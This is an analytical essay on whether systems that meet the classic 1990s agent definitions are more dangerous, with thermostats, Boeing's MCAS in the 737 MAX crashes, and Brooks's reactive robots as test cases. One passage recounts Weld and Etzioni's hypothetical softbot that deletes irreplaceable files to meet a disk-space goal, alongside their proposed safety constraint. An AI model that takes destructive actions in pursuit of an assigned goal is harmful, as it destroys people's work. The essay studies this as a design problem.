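# Harmless systems that meet the classic agent criteria, and dangerous systems that fail them

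## The agent criteria of the 1990s and how a counterexample to them works

In computer science, an agent is roughly a program or machine that acts by itself in some environment instead of waiting for a person to direct each step. Artificial intelligence researchers took a serious interest in building agents from the late 1980s, and people soon used the word for email assistants, mobile robots, air-traffic control programs and much else. Several researchers tried to define the term with criteria, such as running without supervision, noticing changes in the surroundings and taking some initiative.

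People who worry about harm from AI systems now often also use the criteria to sort those systems by how agent-like they are, on the view that more agency brings more risk. However, some harmless devices meet most of the 1990s criteria, and some damaging ones seem to meet few of them. What such cases prove depends on the exact wording of the criteria and on which claim the case is meant to refute.

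### Three definitions

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the young field, gave a list that later writers still use. They called it the weak notion of agency, meaning the undemanding one, and it has four properties:

- Autonomy: they work without "the direct intervention of humans or others", and to some extent they control what they do and what state they are in internally.
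- Social ability: they interact with other agents, and possibly with people, through "some kind of agent-communication language".
- Reactivity: they perceive their environment and "respond in a timely fashion to changes that occur in it". The environment may be the physical world, a user at a screen, other agents or the Internet.
- Pro-activeness: besides responding to events, they "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

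They had a modest system in mind, a background process on a Unix computer with these four properties. They also described a strong notion, in which an agent is also a system that people design or describe in terms of mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The strong notion is a poor test because, as they concede, such descriptions fit almost anything, even a light switch that passes current when it "believes" someone wants it to.

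A year later Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten existing definitions and found that they disagreed on what separates an agent from ordinary software. Their own one-sentence definition has five parts. An autonomous agent is a system that is "situated within and a part of an environment", senses that environment and acts on it, does so "over time" as a continuing process, acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and acts so as to affect what it will sense in the future.

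Goals that a designer built in count as the system's "own agenda", so that requirement is weaker than it sounds. The requirement about the environment is stricter than it first appears, because it makes agency depend on where the system is, and a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent when someone turns off the lights.

The Franklin-Graesser definition overlaps with the weak notion, but a machine can meet one and fail the other. Franklin and Graesser say that every agent in their sense is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. They treat communication as optional, while Wooldridge and Jennings require it. They also require that a system's actions affect its later input, which Wooldridge and Jennings do not. Franklin and Graesser's definition includes very simple systems, and they accept that a thermostat and a bacterium meet it.

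The broadest of the three criteria comes from the field's standard textbook. In its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which include hands, motors and output on a screen. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that every program is an agent under this definition if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if taking input counts as sensing and giving output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig would probably have accepted this, since one of their own examples is a pocket calculator's square-root function, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings had found the same problem with another loose criterion,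 "autonomous rational action", which a transistor meets.

"Autonomy" also has different meanings. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is determined by its own experience rather than by knowledge its designer put in. Wooldridge and Jennings use the word more loosely, to mean freedom from immediate human control. A machine that follows fixed rules unattended for twenty years is highly autonomous in this looser sense but not at all autonomous in Russell and Norvig's. This report uses the looser sense because it is closer to what people have in mind when they worry about autonomous machines.

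### The payroll program

Franklin and Graesser used a payroll program as a clear example of something that is not an agent. Suppose a company runs one at the end of each month. A clerk loads the hours everybody worked, and the program calculates pay and deductions, prints the payslips, and stops.

Franklin and Graesser are willing to say that the payroll program senses and acts on an environment, with the hours as its input and the payslips as its action. It arguably has an agenda too, since built-in goals count. But it fails the other two parts of the definition. It doesn't act over time, because it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". And its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since the payslips for March don't change the hours worked in April. Either failure is enough to disqualify it, and Franklin and Graesser think that one or the other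 disqualifies most ordinary programs, however generously one defines the environment.

That last remark is a little too confident. They ask, about a rival definition, what to say of a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month, without waiting for a clerk. Real payroll software also keeps running totals for the tax year, which it writes in March and reads back in April, so some of its output does return as input. One can reply that the file of totals is the program's own memory, not part of an environment it acts on, and that a monthly timer provides little continuity. That seems right, but it depends on how broadly one reads the terms, which the definition doesn't settle.

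Their spell-checker example shows that meeting the criteria may have little to do with how dangerous a program is. A spell checker that runs when the writer asks for it fails the criteria for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that watches the writer type and corrects words as they appear "might well be an agent". The two could share a dictionary and make the same mistakes, and though the second may be more annoying, it isn't dangerous.

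### Harm was never part of the test

After defining agents, Franklin and Graesser classified them in a tree modeled on biological taxonomy. The tree divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, and divides computational agents into artificial-life creatures and software agents. Software agents fall into three classes: task-specific programs, entertainment programs and computer viruses. The example of a task-specific program is Sumpy, which moves through a file system compressing and backing up files, and sleeps when the machine is busy. Sumpy and a virus therefore both meet the definition of an agent, and they belong to neighboring classes in the tree. Franklin and Graesser noted that some agents might be hard to stop, and that a user may be unable to call back a mobile agent on the Internet, but they didn't account for this in their definition.

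Wooldridge and Jennings left harm out as well. They place benevolence, the assumption that an agent will always try to do what someone asks of it, outside the weak notion, among the "other attributes" that people sometimes discuss. Their stated subject was the "design and construction of intelligent agents", and they worried that without some discussion the word "agent" would become a "noise" term. Russell and Norvig state more explicitly that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else. None of these authors offered a test of danger, so calling their criteria a bad test of danger is not a criticism of them.

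Some agent researchers of the time thought carefully about harm, and they treated safety as a separate property for designers to add. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a softbot, a software robot that works by issuing operating-system commands, with orders to bring disk use below 90 percent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they proposed a constraint called dont-disturb, which takes a logical sentence such as "this file is on tape or this file exists" and forbids any action that would make a true instance of it false. Before the softbot's planning program includes a deletion in its plan, it checks the deletion against the constraint. If the file is not on tape, the program can add a step that archives it first, or it can reject the deletion and search for another way to free up space. If there is no safe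 way, the softbot should refuse the order.

Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe when it is guaranteed to keep such constraints. The softbot with the constraint and the softbot without it are equally autonomous and pursue their goal with equal persistence, but only the one without it destroys someone's work.

### How the criteria became a measure of risk

People who judge risk by these criteria now do so mostly because of autonomy. If a program only produces text or a recommendation, a person usually has to act on it before it affects the world, and may catch a mistake. If the program itself acts, that check is weaker or missing. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), argues that agents that fail can do more harm than other systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. (Jennings and Russell are both senior advisers to the report.) The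 report concedes that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability remain few and unstandardised, so the argument rests more on this mechanism than on accident counts.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next to one that writes and runs new code. It concludes that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". It explicitly links today's agents to the 1995 list and includes both reactivity and proactivity in its inventory of agent functions. Its evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news stories, sorted by the human values at stake. This evidence can show how autonomy might make things worse, but not how often it does.

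Another motive is regulation. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an agent, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, and drew out four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They want graded scales, like the levels used for self-driving cars, so that a system that only executes a fixed workflow gets lighter oversight than one that acts independently. This is sensible, because regulators have to sort systems before accidents happen, and they can try to assess a system's degree of agency in advance.

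Some of the newer frameworks build impact into their definition of agency, which makes them awkward for testing whether agency and danger go together. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) counts "directness of impact", the degree to which a system affects the world with no human in between, as one of four marks of agency. It therefore says that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, since they affect only the product in front of them. Such a definition partly links agency to harm in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, keeps the two apart by requiring a system to meet every agency criterion and, separately, at least one impact criterion. The 1990s definitions are useful for the same reason. They don't include harm, so whether the agents they describe are dangerous is an open question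 that can be investigated.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Agents are dangerous" can mean at least three things. Write A for "meets the agent criteria" and D for "is dangerous".

1. Sufficiency: meeting the criteria is enough for danger. Every A is D.
2. Necessity: danger requires meeting the criteria. Every D is A.
3. Likelihood: meeting the criteria makes danger more likely. The probability of D given A is higher than the probability of D given not-A.

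Hardly anyone asserts the sufficiency claim, though loose talk about autonomous machines often suggests it. Serious work comes closer to the necessity claim, which is equivalent to saying that whatever isn't an agent is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws on a similar intuition when it proposes building a "non-agentic AI system that is trustworthy and safe by design", but the proposal is for one particular kind of system and doesn't imply the general claim. Mitchell and colleagues defend a version of the likelihood claim.

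The sufficiency and necessity claims are universal, so one good counterexample is enough to refute either. A harmless machine that clearly meets the criteria refutes the sufficiency claim, and a dangerous machine that clearly fails them refutes the necessity claim. It does not matter how unusual the machine is or how someone found it.

The likelihood claim is a different sort of thing, and no pile of counterexamples can refute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were a thousand systems in the world, divided like this:

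| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the criteria | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Fails the criteria | 80 | 720 | 10% |

In this world agents are three times as likely to be dangerous as other systems, so the likelihood claim is true. There are also 140 harmless agents and 80 dangerous non-agents. A writer who picked six striking cases from each of those groups would have twelve genuine counterexamples to the universal claims and no information at all about the 30 percent and the 10 percent. (More than half of the dangerous systems are non-agents here, simply because there are so many more non-agents. Someone who watched only the agents would miss them.)

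Testing the likelihood claim would require choosing systems without first looking at their harm, then scoring and comparing them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* can't serve as that sample because it leaves out every system that fails an agency criterion, so it offers nothing to compare the agents with. Even in a fair sample, people may have given agents the riskier jobs, and the jobs would then explain some of the difference in harm. Hand-picked cases can refute the two universal claims and suggest what else might be causing the harm.

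### What counts as dangerous, and how to score a system

A system is dangerous here if it can cause serious harm to people, property or institutions in realistic use, whether by accident, by misuse or by escaping human control. These three routes correspond to categories used by Bengio and colleagues, who separate malicious use from malfunctions and count loss of control as a malfunction. Their third category is systemic risks, such as job losses across an economy. Such harm counts here only if one can trace it to a particular system.

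The definition says "able to" because a machine can be dangerous for years before anything goes wrong. A clean record is therefore evidence of harmlessness but not proof, and its strength depends on how many of the machines there are and how long people have used them. The phrase "realistic use" rules out calling a pocket calculator dangerous because someone could throw it at a colleague. It also requires judging a system in the setting where people actually use it, much as Franklin and Graesser judged whether something was an agent relative to its surroundings. A bug in the payroll program, for example, is a nuisance in a small office but could leave thousands of people without wages in a large hospital system.

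Each system then gets a score on both main definitions. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion is scored from zero to four, with one point for each property. The Franklin-Graesser definition is pass or fail, since a system has to satisfy all its parts. Russell and Norvig's definition is not scored. If every program meets it, the sufficiency claim is false, because pocket calculators meet it, and the necessity claim is true but uninformative about danger, because all software meets it.

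Both scores come in two versions. On the strict reading, a criterion counts only when the system clearly meets it. On the lenient reading, it counts whenever the wording can be stretched to fit. Suppose the payroll program that starts itself on the last day of the month also had a window with buttons. On the strict reading it would score zero, or perhaps one for running unattended. On the lenient reading it would score four, because it runs without a clerk, communicates with people through its window, responds to this month's hours, and starts up on its own initiative. Franklin and Graesser also ask how the Wooldridge-Jennings list would treat payroll software with such a window and a "decidedly primitive communication language".

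The same trouble arises with newer software. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the field still has no standard definition, and the five dimensions they propose (environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time) leave similar room for argument. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares current agents built on language models with the classic properties and finds that they clearly react to their surroundings, but that their dependence on prompts makes it hard to say whether they are autonomous.

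A harmless machine is a convincing counterexample to sufficiency only if it meets the criteria on the strict reading. Otherwise, a defender can say that it was never really an agent. To be a convincing counterexample to necessity, a dangerous machine must fail the criteria even on the lenient reading, or the defender can stretch a criterion until the machine fits. Few dangerous machines will fail the lenient reading. But a defender who stretches the criteria to include a dangerous machine has to stretch them equally for the payroll program, and criteria that admit the payroll program no longer separate agents from ordinary programs, as Franklin and Graesser meant their definition to do.

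## Thermostats and an aircraft control system built on the same loop

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that anyone has seriously called an agent, and few people fear one, so it is a natural first test of the claim that any machine meeting the agent criteria is dangerous. Boeing built the same kind of mechanism into the 737 MAX airliner, where it played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

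### The feedback loop

Both machines are feedback controllers. A feedback controller acts on some quantity, measures the result, and uses the measurement to set its next action. A household thermostat repeats four steps:

1. Measure the temperature of the room.
2. Compare it with the set point, the temperature that somebody has chosen.
3. Switch the heater on or off, or leave it alone, depending on the difference.
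4. Measure again, in a room that the heater has by now warmed or allowed to cool.

Suppose a thermostat's set point is 20 degrees Celsius, with a band of half a degree on either side. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading falls to 19.5 and off when it rises to 20.5. Between those limits, it leaves the heater as it is. If the room gains 0.1 degrees a minute with the heater on and loses 0.05 degrees a minute with it off, the heater repeatedly runs for ten minutes to warm the room from 19.5 to 20.5, then stays off for twenty while the room cools back to 19.5. Without the band, the heater would keep switching on and off as the reading wavered around 20. The band also gives the thermostat a very small memory, since at exactly 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

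The loop is stable because each action shrinks the error that triggered it, which engineers call negative feedback. But the thermostat responds to the thermometer's reading, so it controls the room's temperature only if that reading is right. If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the reading still stays between 19.5 and 20.5 while the room's temperature varies between 22.5 and 23.5. If the thermometer sticks at 15, the heater never turns off, and the room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it.

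### Scoring the thermostat

Franklin and Graesser placed the thermostat among the simplest agents, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". They conceded that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes", but the thermostat meets every part of their definition. It sits in a room, senses the temperature and acts on it for years at a time, has a built-in goal, and changes what it will measure next. Franklin's *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (1997) also counts the thermostat as an agent rather than an instrument. He wrote that the carpenter acts when a hammer drives a nail, and the driver acts when a car moves, but a thermostat itself acts to keep the temperature within a range.

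The weak notion of agency is harder to satisfy. In his later teaching material, Wooldridge calls the thermostat an agent, but he lists it under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents" and says that its decision making is trivial. He describes pro-activeness there as generating goals and trying to achieve them, while being "not driven solely by events". A thermostat is driven solely by events, and it doesn't communicate with other agents in any ordinary sense. On a strict reading, it therefore meets two of the four conditions, autonomy and reactivity. On a lenient reading it meets all four, because the signal to the heater can count as a message and starting the heater unasked can count as initiative.

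Franklin and Graesser have some trouble with pro-activeness too. They require every agent to be goal-oriented, which they explain as meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment", but a thermostat seems to do nothing more than respond to its environment.

The thermostat is a good counterexample to the sufficiency claim if "agent" is used in Franklin and Graesser's sense. If it is used in the sense of the weak notion of agency, a defender of the claim can fairly reply that a thermostat is not an agent.

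A thermostat in an ordinary home can be called harmless because a failure develops over hours, and the people there can feel the change in temperature and switch the heater by hand. Even so, a heating failure in January can burst pipes or endanger a frail person who lives alone. The same device would not be harmless if it controlled the cooling of a chemical reactor.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

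John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He gave it three, each corresponding to a state of the device: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo.

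He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. The thermostat also meets his conditions for a list of beliefs, which are that the beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as new observations come in, and lead to behaviour that serves the machine's goals, and that the list should be no longer than necessary. The last condition rules out beliefs for stones, since a stone does nothing that needs explaining.

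McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he saw some benefit in doing so, because the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. Ascribing beliefs can also help in finding faults. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, which kept the system from shutting off the hot water.

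Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle made fun of this idea and said that he admired McCarthy's courage. Wooldridge's material quotes a more serious objection from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who argued that describing a light switch in terms of beliefs is coherent but "does not buy us anything", because we already understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply.

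This objection seems right about the thermostat, and McCarthy nearly conceded it. It is weaker for a machine whose workings the speaker doesn't know. Either way, calling a reading a belief doesn't change what the machine can do, so it can't make a thermostat more dangerous.

### A thermostat for the angle of the nose

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, is software in the flight control computers of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests and analysis indicated that they would probably worsen the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first MAX crash, Boeing needed MCAS to pass a certification rule about how heavy the controls feel as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also needed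 it to make the MAX fly so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

MCAS controls the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A small vane on the side of the nose measures the angle by lining up with the airflow. MCAS compares the reading with a threshold that depends on the aircraft's speed. If the reading is higher, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail, so that the nose goes down. This lowers the angle of attack and therefore the next reading. Once the reading has fallen far enough, MCAS moves the stabilizer back. MCAS acts only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

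The MAX has a vane on each side and two flight control computers, each of which reads the vane on its own side. Only one computer runs MCAS on a given flight, so MCAS relied on a single vane. On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, it relied on the left vane, which read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted the left sensor the day before, and KNKT concluded that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it.

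In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit at low speeds to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 in the nose-down direction. The limit applied to each command separately, so two full commands without any correction could move the stabilizer to its full nose-down position.

Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS gave a new command, starting from the stabilizer's current position. Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the switch until the aircraft was back in balance, which would have prevented the errors from adding up. If a pilot released it too soon, only part of the movement was reversed, and the next command could add to what remained.

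KNKT identified three ways the pilots could counter MCAS. They could stop using the electric trim switches, so that MCAS would not reset. They could hold the switches long enough each time to undo the whole movement. Or they could cut power to the trim motor with two switches beside the thrust levers and turn the trim wheel by hand. The obvious response when the nose drops is to pull back on the control column, which normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737. Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to be able to lower the nose while a pilot is pulling it up.

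### The two crashes

The same aircraft had completed a flight with the same bad sensor the evening before. MCAS activated twelve times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. They mentioned neither the switches nor the stall warning that was shaking the captain's control column in their report.

The next morning's crew knew none of this, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The false reading also set off the stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew faced several apparent problems at once. In the last six and a half minutes of the flight, MCAS activated more than twenty times. The captain answered most of the activations with several seconds of nose-up trim and kept control. Then he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's inputs were shorter. Over the next minute, MCAS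 trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in total and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. On the cockpit's trim scale, where zero is fully nose-down, the setting fell from 5.4 to 0.3. The first officer was soon pulling on the column with more than 100 pounds of force, above the 75-pound limit in the certification rules. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

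Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, Key.Aero reported. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which was acting on a false angle-of-attack reading. The American investigators at the NTSB agreed that MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the ground, but thought a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. They also called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading, saying that Boeing had told all MAX operators about MCAS four months before the crash. The two agencies disagree about why the sensor failed and how much the pilots could have known, but neither denies that MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor.

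In its account of the crash, Flightradar24 wrote that the bad data caused the aircraft "to believe its AOA [angle of attack] was much higher than it actually was". McCarthy defended this kind of language, and it is useful here because it places the fault in the reading. The program responded as specified for an angle that high.

### Same score, different machine

MCAS passes the Franklin-Graesser definition for the same reasons as the thermostat. It is part of an aircraft in flight, senses the angle of attack and acts on it, keeps doing so for as long as the conditions hold, and has a built-in goal, and its actions change its later readings. Like the thermostat, it meets two of the weak notion's four criteria on the strict reading, autonomy and reactivity. It fails the other two because it generates no goals and converses with nobody. On the lenient reading it again meets all four, since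 the pilots' trim switches can be counted as a way of communicating with it.

| | Household thermostat | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin-Graesser definition | Pass | Pass |
| Weak notion, strict | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Weak notion, lenient | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| What it moves | A heater | The horizontal stabilizer |
| What it measures with | One thermometer | One vane, though the aircraft has two |
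| Time to correct an error | Hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Cost of an uncorrected error | Usually discomfort | The aircraft and everyone on board |

Neither the thermostat nor MCAS plans, learns or models the world. Franklin and Graesser mention an older classification that calls such systems "regulation agents", which react to each input as it arrives and always have a set response. Neither resists interference, except by repeating its rule when the reading triggers it. If anything, the thermostat is the more persistent agent, since it works all winter, while MCAS does nothing on most flights.

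Unlike a domestic heater, the stabilizer can overpower a person, even a pilot pulling as hard as he can.

Like MCAS, the thermostat relies on one sensor, but the people in the room can feel the temperature themselves, and they usually trust that over the thermometer on the wall. The Lion Air pilots had no such check. The aircraft had a good second vane, but MCAS didn't use it. Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but a software mistake tied the warning to an optional display. Only about a fifth of airlines had bought the display, and Lion Air wasn't one of them.

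A human check is useful only if the person has enough time to carry it out. Someone with a faulty thermostat can take hours to work out what is wrong. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crew that survived needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was going on, which is a different task from responding to a single command.

If the NTSB is right that the Ethiopian aircraft lost its vane, then on a strict reading MCAS had arguably stopped being an agent by the time it became lethal. It was still moving the tail but would no longer have been able to sense the effect, like Franklin and Graesser's camera robot in the dark.

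### Was it only a design fault?

An engineer might object that MCAS killed people because it was badly designed, and that calling it an "agent" adds nothing to that explanation.

KNKT wrote that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design and did not include redundancy". Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the more rigorous kinds of failure analysis. In the simulator, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement or repeated commands. A "hazardous" rating would have required sensors with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, which generally means using two. KNKT estimated that the sensors on the MAX fleet had failed about once in a million flight hours, but it based this on a single failure and noted that the same sensor is more reliable on other aircraft.

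But the objection supports the comparison, because the agent criteria leave out all the faults the engineer points to. If Boeing had made MCAS read both vanes, switch itself off when they disagreed, and give no more than one command at a time, it would have been far safer but would have scored the same on both definitions.

The engineer's claim that the case has nothing to do with agency is weaker. KNKT counted 25 occasions in 17 years when the stall warning on a 737 went off during or shortly after takeoff, mostly because of a faulty angle sensor. On older models, a false reading could shake the control column and mislead the crew, but those models had no MCAS to move the tail in response. Boeing made the false reading much more dangerous by letting software act on it without a pilot's command, which is autonomy in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense. A thermostat has just as much autonomy in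 that sense, but a false reading only makes it run a heater for too long.

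## Reactive robots and robots that follow a fixed script

A thermostat and MCAS each run a single loop between a sensor and a motor. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building mobile robots that ran many such loops side by side. Franklin and Graesser drew their definition of an agent from examples that included one of these robots, a can collector called Herbert. The factory robots of the time were much less agent-like but, unlike Brooks's robots, they killed people.

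### Layers instead of a plan

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided a robot's control program by behaviour. Most robot builders at the time divided it into stages. The robot sensed its surroundings, fitted the readings into a model of the world, made a plan and carried it out, so it could do nothing until every stage worked. In Brooks's design, each layer connects sensors to motors and produces something the robot can do. The engineer builds and debugs the lowest layer, then adds the next layer on top without changing the one below. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones.

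A layer consists of small modules that send each other messages along wires and share no memory. A higher layer can inhibit a lower module by blocking its output for a short time, or suppress it by replacing its usual input with a message from the higher layer. The lower layer keeps running throughout and regains control when the higher layer's messages stop.

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers:

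- Avoid: twelve sonars measure the distance to nearby objects. The program treats each object as a push away from it, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance, and moves the robot in the direction of the total push if that is large enough. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
- Wander: every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random heading, adds it to the pushes, and sends the result in place of the avoiding layer's command.
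- Explore: this layer finds a distant open space and heads for it, suppressing the random headings.

Suppose only the avoiding layer is running, with a wall one metre to the robot's left and a person two metres to its right. If an object at one metre pushes with a strength of 1, the wall pushes the robot right with a strength of 1 and the person pushes it left with a strength of 1/4. The robot moves right until the two pushes nearly cancel, about halfway between the wall and the person. Brooks found that two people could herd the robot this way through doors and between rows of disk drives.

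There is no central plan, and these layers need only a minimal map. Brooks (1990) defended this design in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* by arguing that "the world is its own best model". A robot can always take a new sensor reading instead of relying on a stored description that goes out of date.

### How Herbert picked up a can

Herbert wandered around the laboratory's offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, described the fifteen behaviours that moved its arm. None of them contained a list of steps. Each one responded to a few sensors, and its effect on the world set off the next:

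1. A laser range finder detects something shaped like a can, and the base drives until the can is in front of the arm. The base then stops, without sending the arm any message.
2. The arm's controller detects that the wheels have stopped turning. A behaviour called ENGARDE raises the hand from its travelling position, overriding the behaviours that search for objects.
3. ENGARDE switches off, and the default behaviour, DESCEND, lowers the hand. When the fingertips touch the desk, BOUNCE raises the hand and SURFACE moves it forward and slightly down, so that it hops along the desktop.
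4. Two crossed infrared beams in front of the hand detect the can, and EXTEND moves the hand towards it. When the can reaches the point where the beams cross, OVER takes control from EXTEND and lifts the hand straight up. Above the can the beams detect nothing, but EXTEND continues for a moment and carries the hand forward, so that the can passes between the fingers.
5. The can breaks another beam, between the fingers. GRAB overrides the standing command to keep the hand open, and STOP freezes the arm while the slow fingers close.
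6. An arm that is motionless and away from its parking position triggers HOIST, which lifts the can and draws it back, and then HOME, which parks the arm. The base can now move again.

If somebody put a can in the robot Herbert's hand, the fingers closed and the arm retracted, just as if Herbert had found the can on its own. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* describes over 40 behaviours across the whole robot, including some that used a compass to bring the cans home, all running on 24 processors.

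### Is a can collector pro-active?

Herbert meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. They add that each of its layers does too, since each one senses and acts to perform its own task, so they also call Herbert a multiagent system. By the same reasoning, GRAB is probably an agent, about as complicated as a thermostat. Herbert might then contain one agent or dozens, depending on how one divides it up, but the division doesn't change how much harm it could do.

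Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion, Herbert clearly has autonomy and reactivity but no social ability in the ordinary sense. Pro-activeness is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a goal has to be stored in the machine. Brooks wrote that in his robots "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges" from simpler behaviours that are not goal-directed. Herbert's arm controller does not represent collecting a can as a goal. The hand closes on anything that breaks the beam between its fingers, so the arm would presumably have carried off other objects too.

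But Wooldridge and Jennings ask only that an agent "exhibit" goal-directed behaviour, and Herbert did. It set off to look for cans without being told to, and it took them from desks that varied in height and clutter. It also depended less on outside events than a thermostat does, at least if its wandering worked like Allen's, where a timer triggered each new heading.

The behavioural reading seems closer to what Wooldridge and Jennings wrote but isn't clearly right, so on the strict reading Herbert meets two of the four criteria and has a good claim to a third. On the lenient reading it meets all four, if taking a can from someone's hand counts as communication. The dispute is more about Herbert than subsumption, since a later robot, Toto, built a map of landmarks and could travel to a place that a person selected with push buttons. The dispute also has little bearing on danger, because Herbert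 takes the can from the desk whether or not it has a stored goal.

### Why these robots were harmless

Herbert's arm could lift only 1.5 pounds (about 0.7 kilograms) and took about ten seconds to rise from its lowest position to its highest. A behaviour called EXCESS loosened the grip when the force passed a set limit. Another, DEPOSIT, opened the robot's hand if it had caught a person's hand and the person tried to shake it off. The base did not move while the arm was out.

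Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed only one kilogram, sounds more sinister because it followed people. Its lowest layers let it stand and then walk without sensing anything. Further layers used force sensors to adapt its steps to rough ground and whiskers to lift its feet over obstacles. With the top layers running, it walked only when its infrared sensors detected a person, and then it followed them. Brooks planned a faster successor that would weigh 1.6 kilograms and scramble at about three kilometres an hour. At that speed it would have roughly half a joule of kinetic energy, about as much as a small apple that has fallen half a metre.

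These physical limits are better evidence of harmlessness than the robots' short record. Brooks reported that Allen had hit nothing in several hours of running by itself, but said the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". He also conceded that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room might cause a collision. Occasional control failures are acceptable in a one-kilogram robot but not in a forklift.

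### The arm that doesn't sense people

A technician programs a traditional industrial arm by storing a series of positions, and the controller moves the joints through them repeatedly. The controller measures the joint angles to correct the arm's movement, but it cannot detect a person standing in the way. On the strict reading, the arm meets only one of the weak notion's four criteria, autonomy, and it fails the Franklin-Graesser definition because it senses itself and not the environment it acts on.

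The arm scores four on the lenient reading. The joint sensors count as sensing, a signal that the next part is in place counts as both communication and something to react to, and starting another cycle counts as initiative. The arm is therefore not a clean counterexample to the claim that only agents are dangerous. However, the criterion it most plainly fails is reactivity, which would have made it safer.

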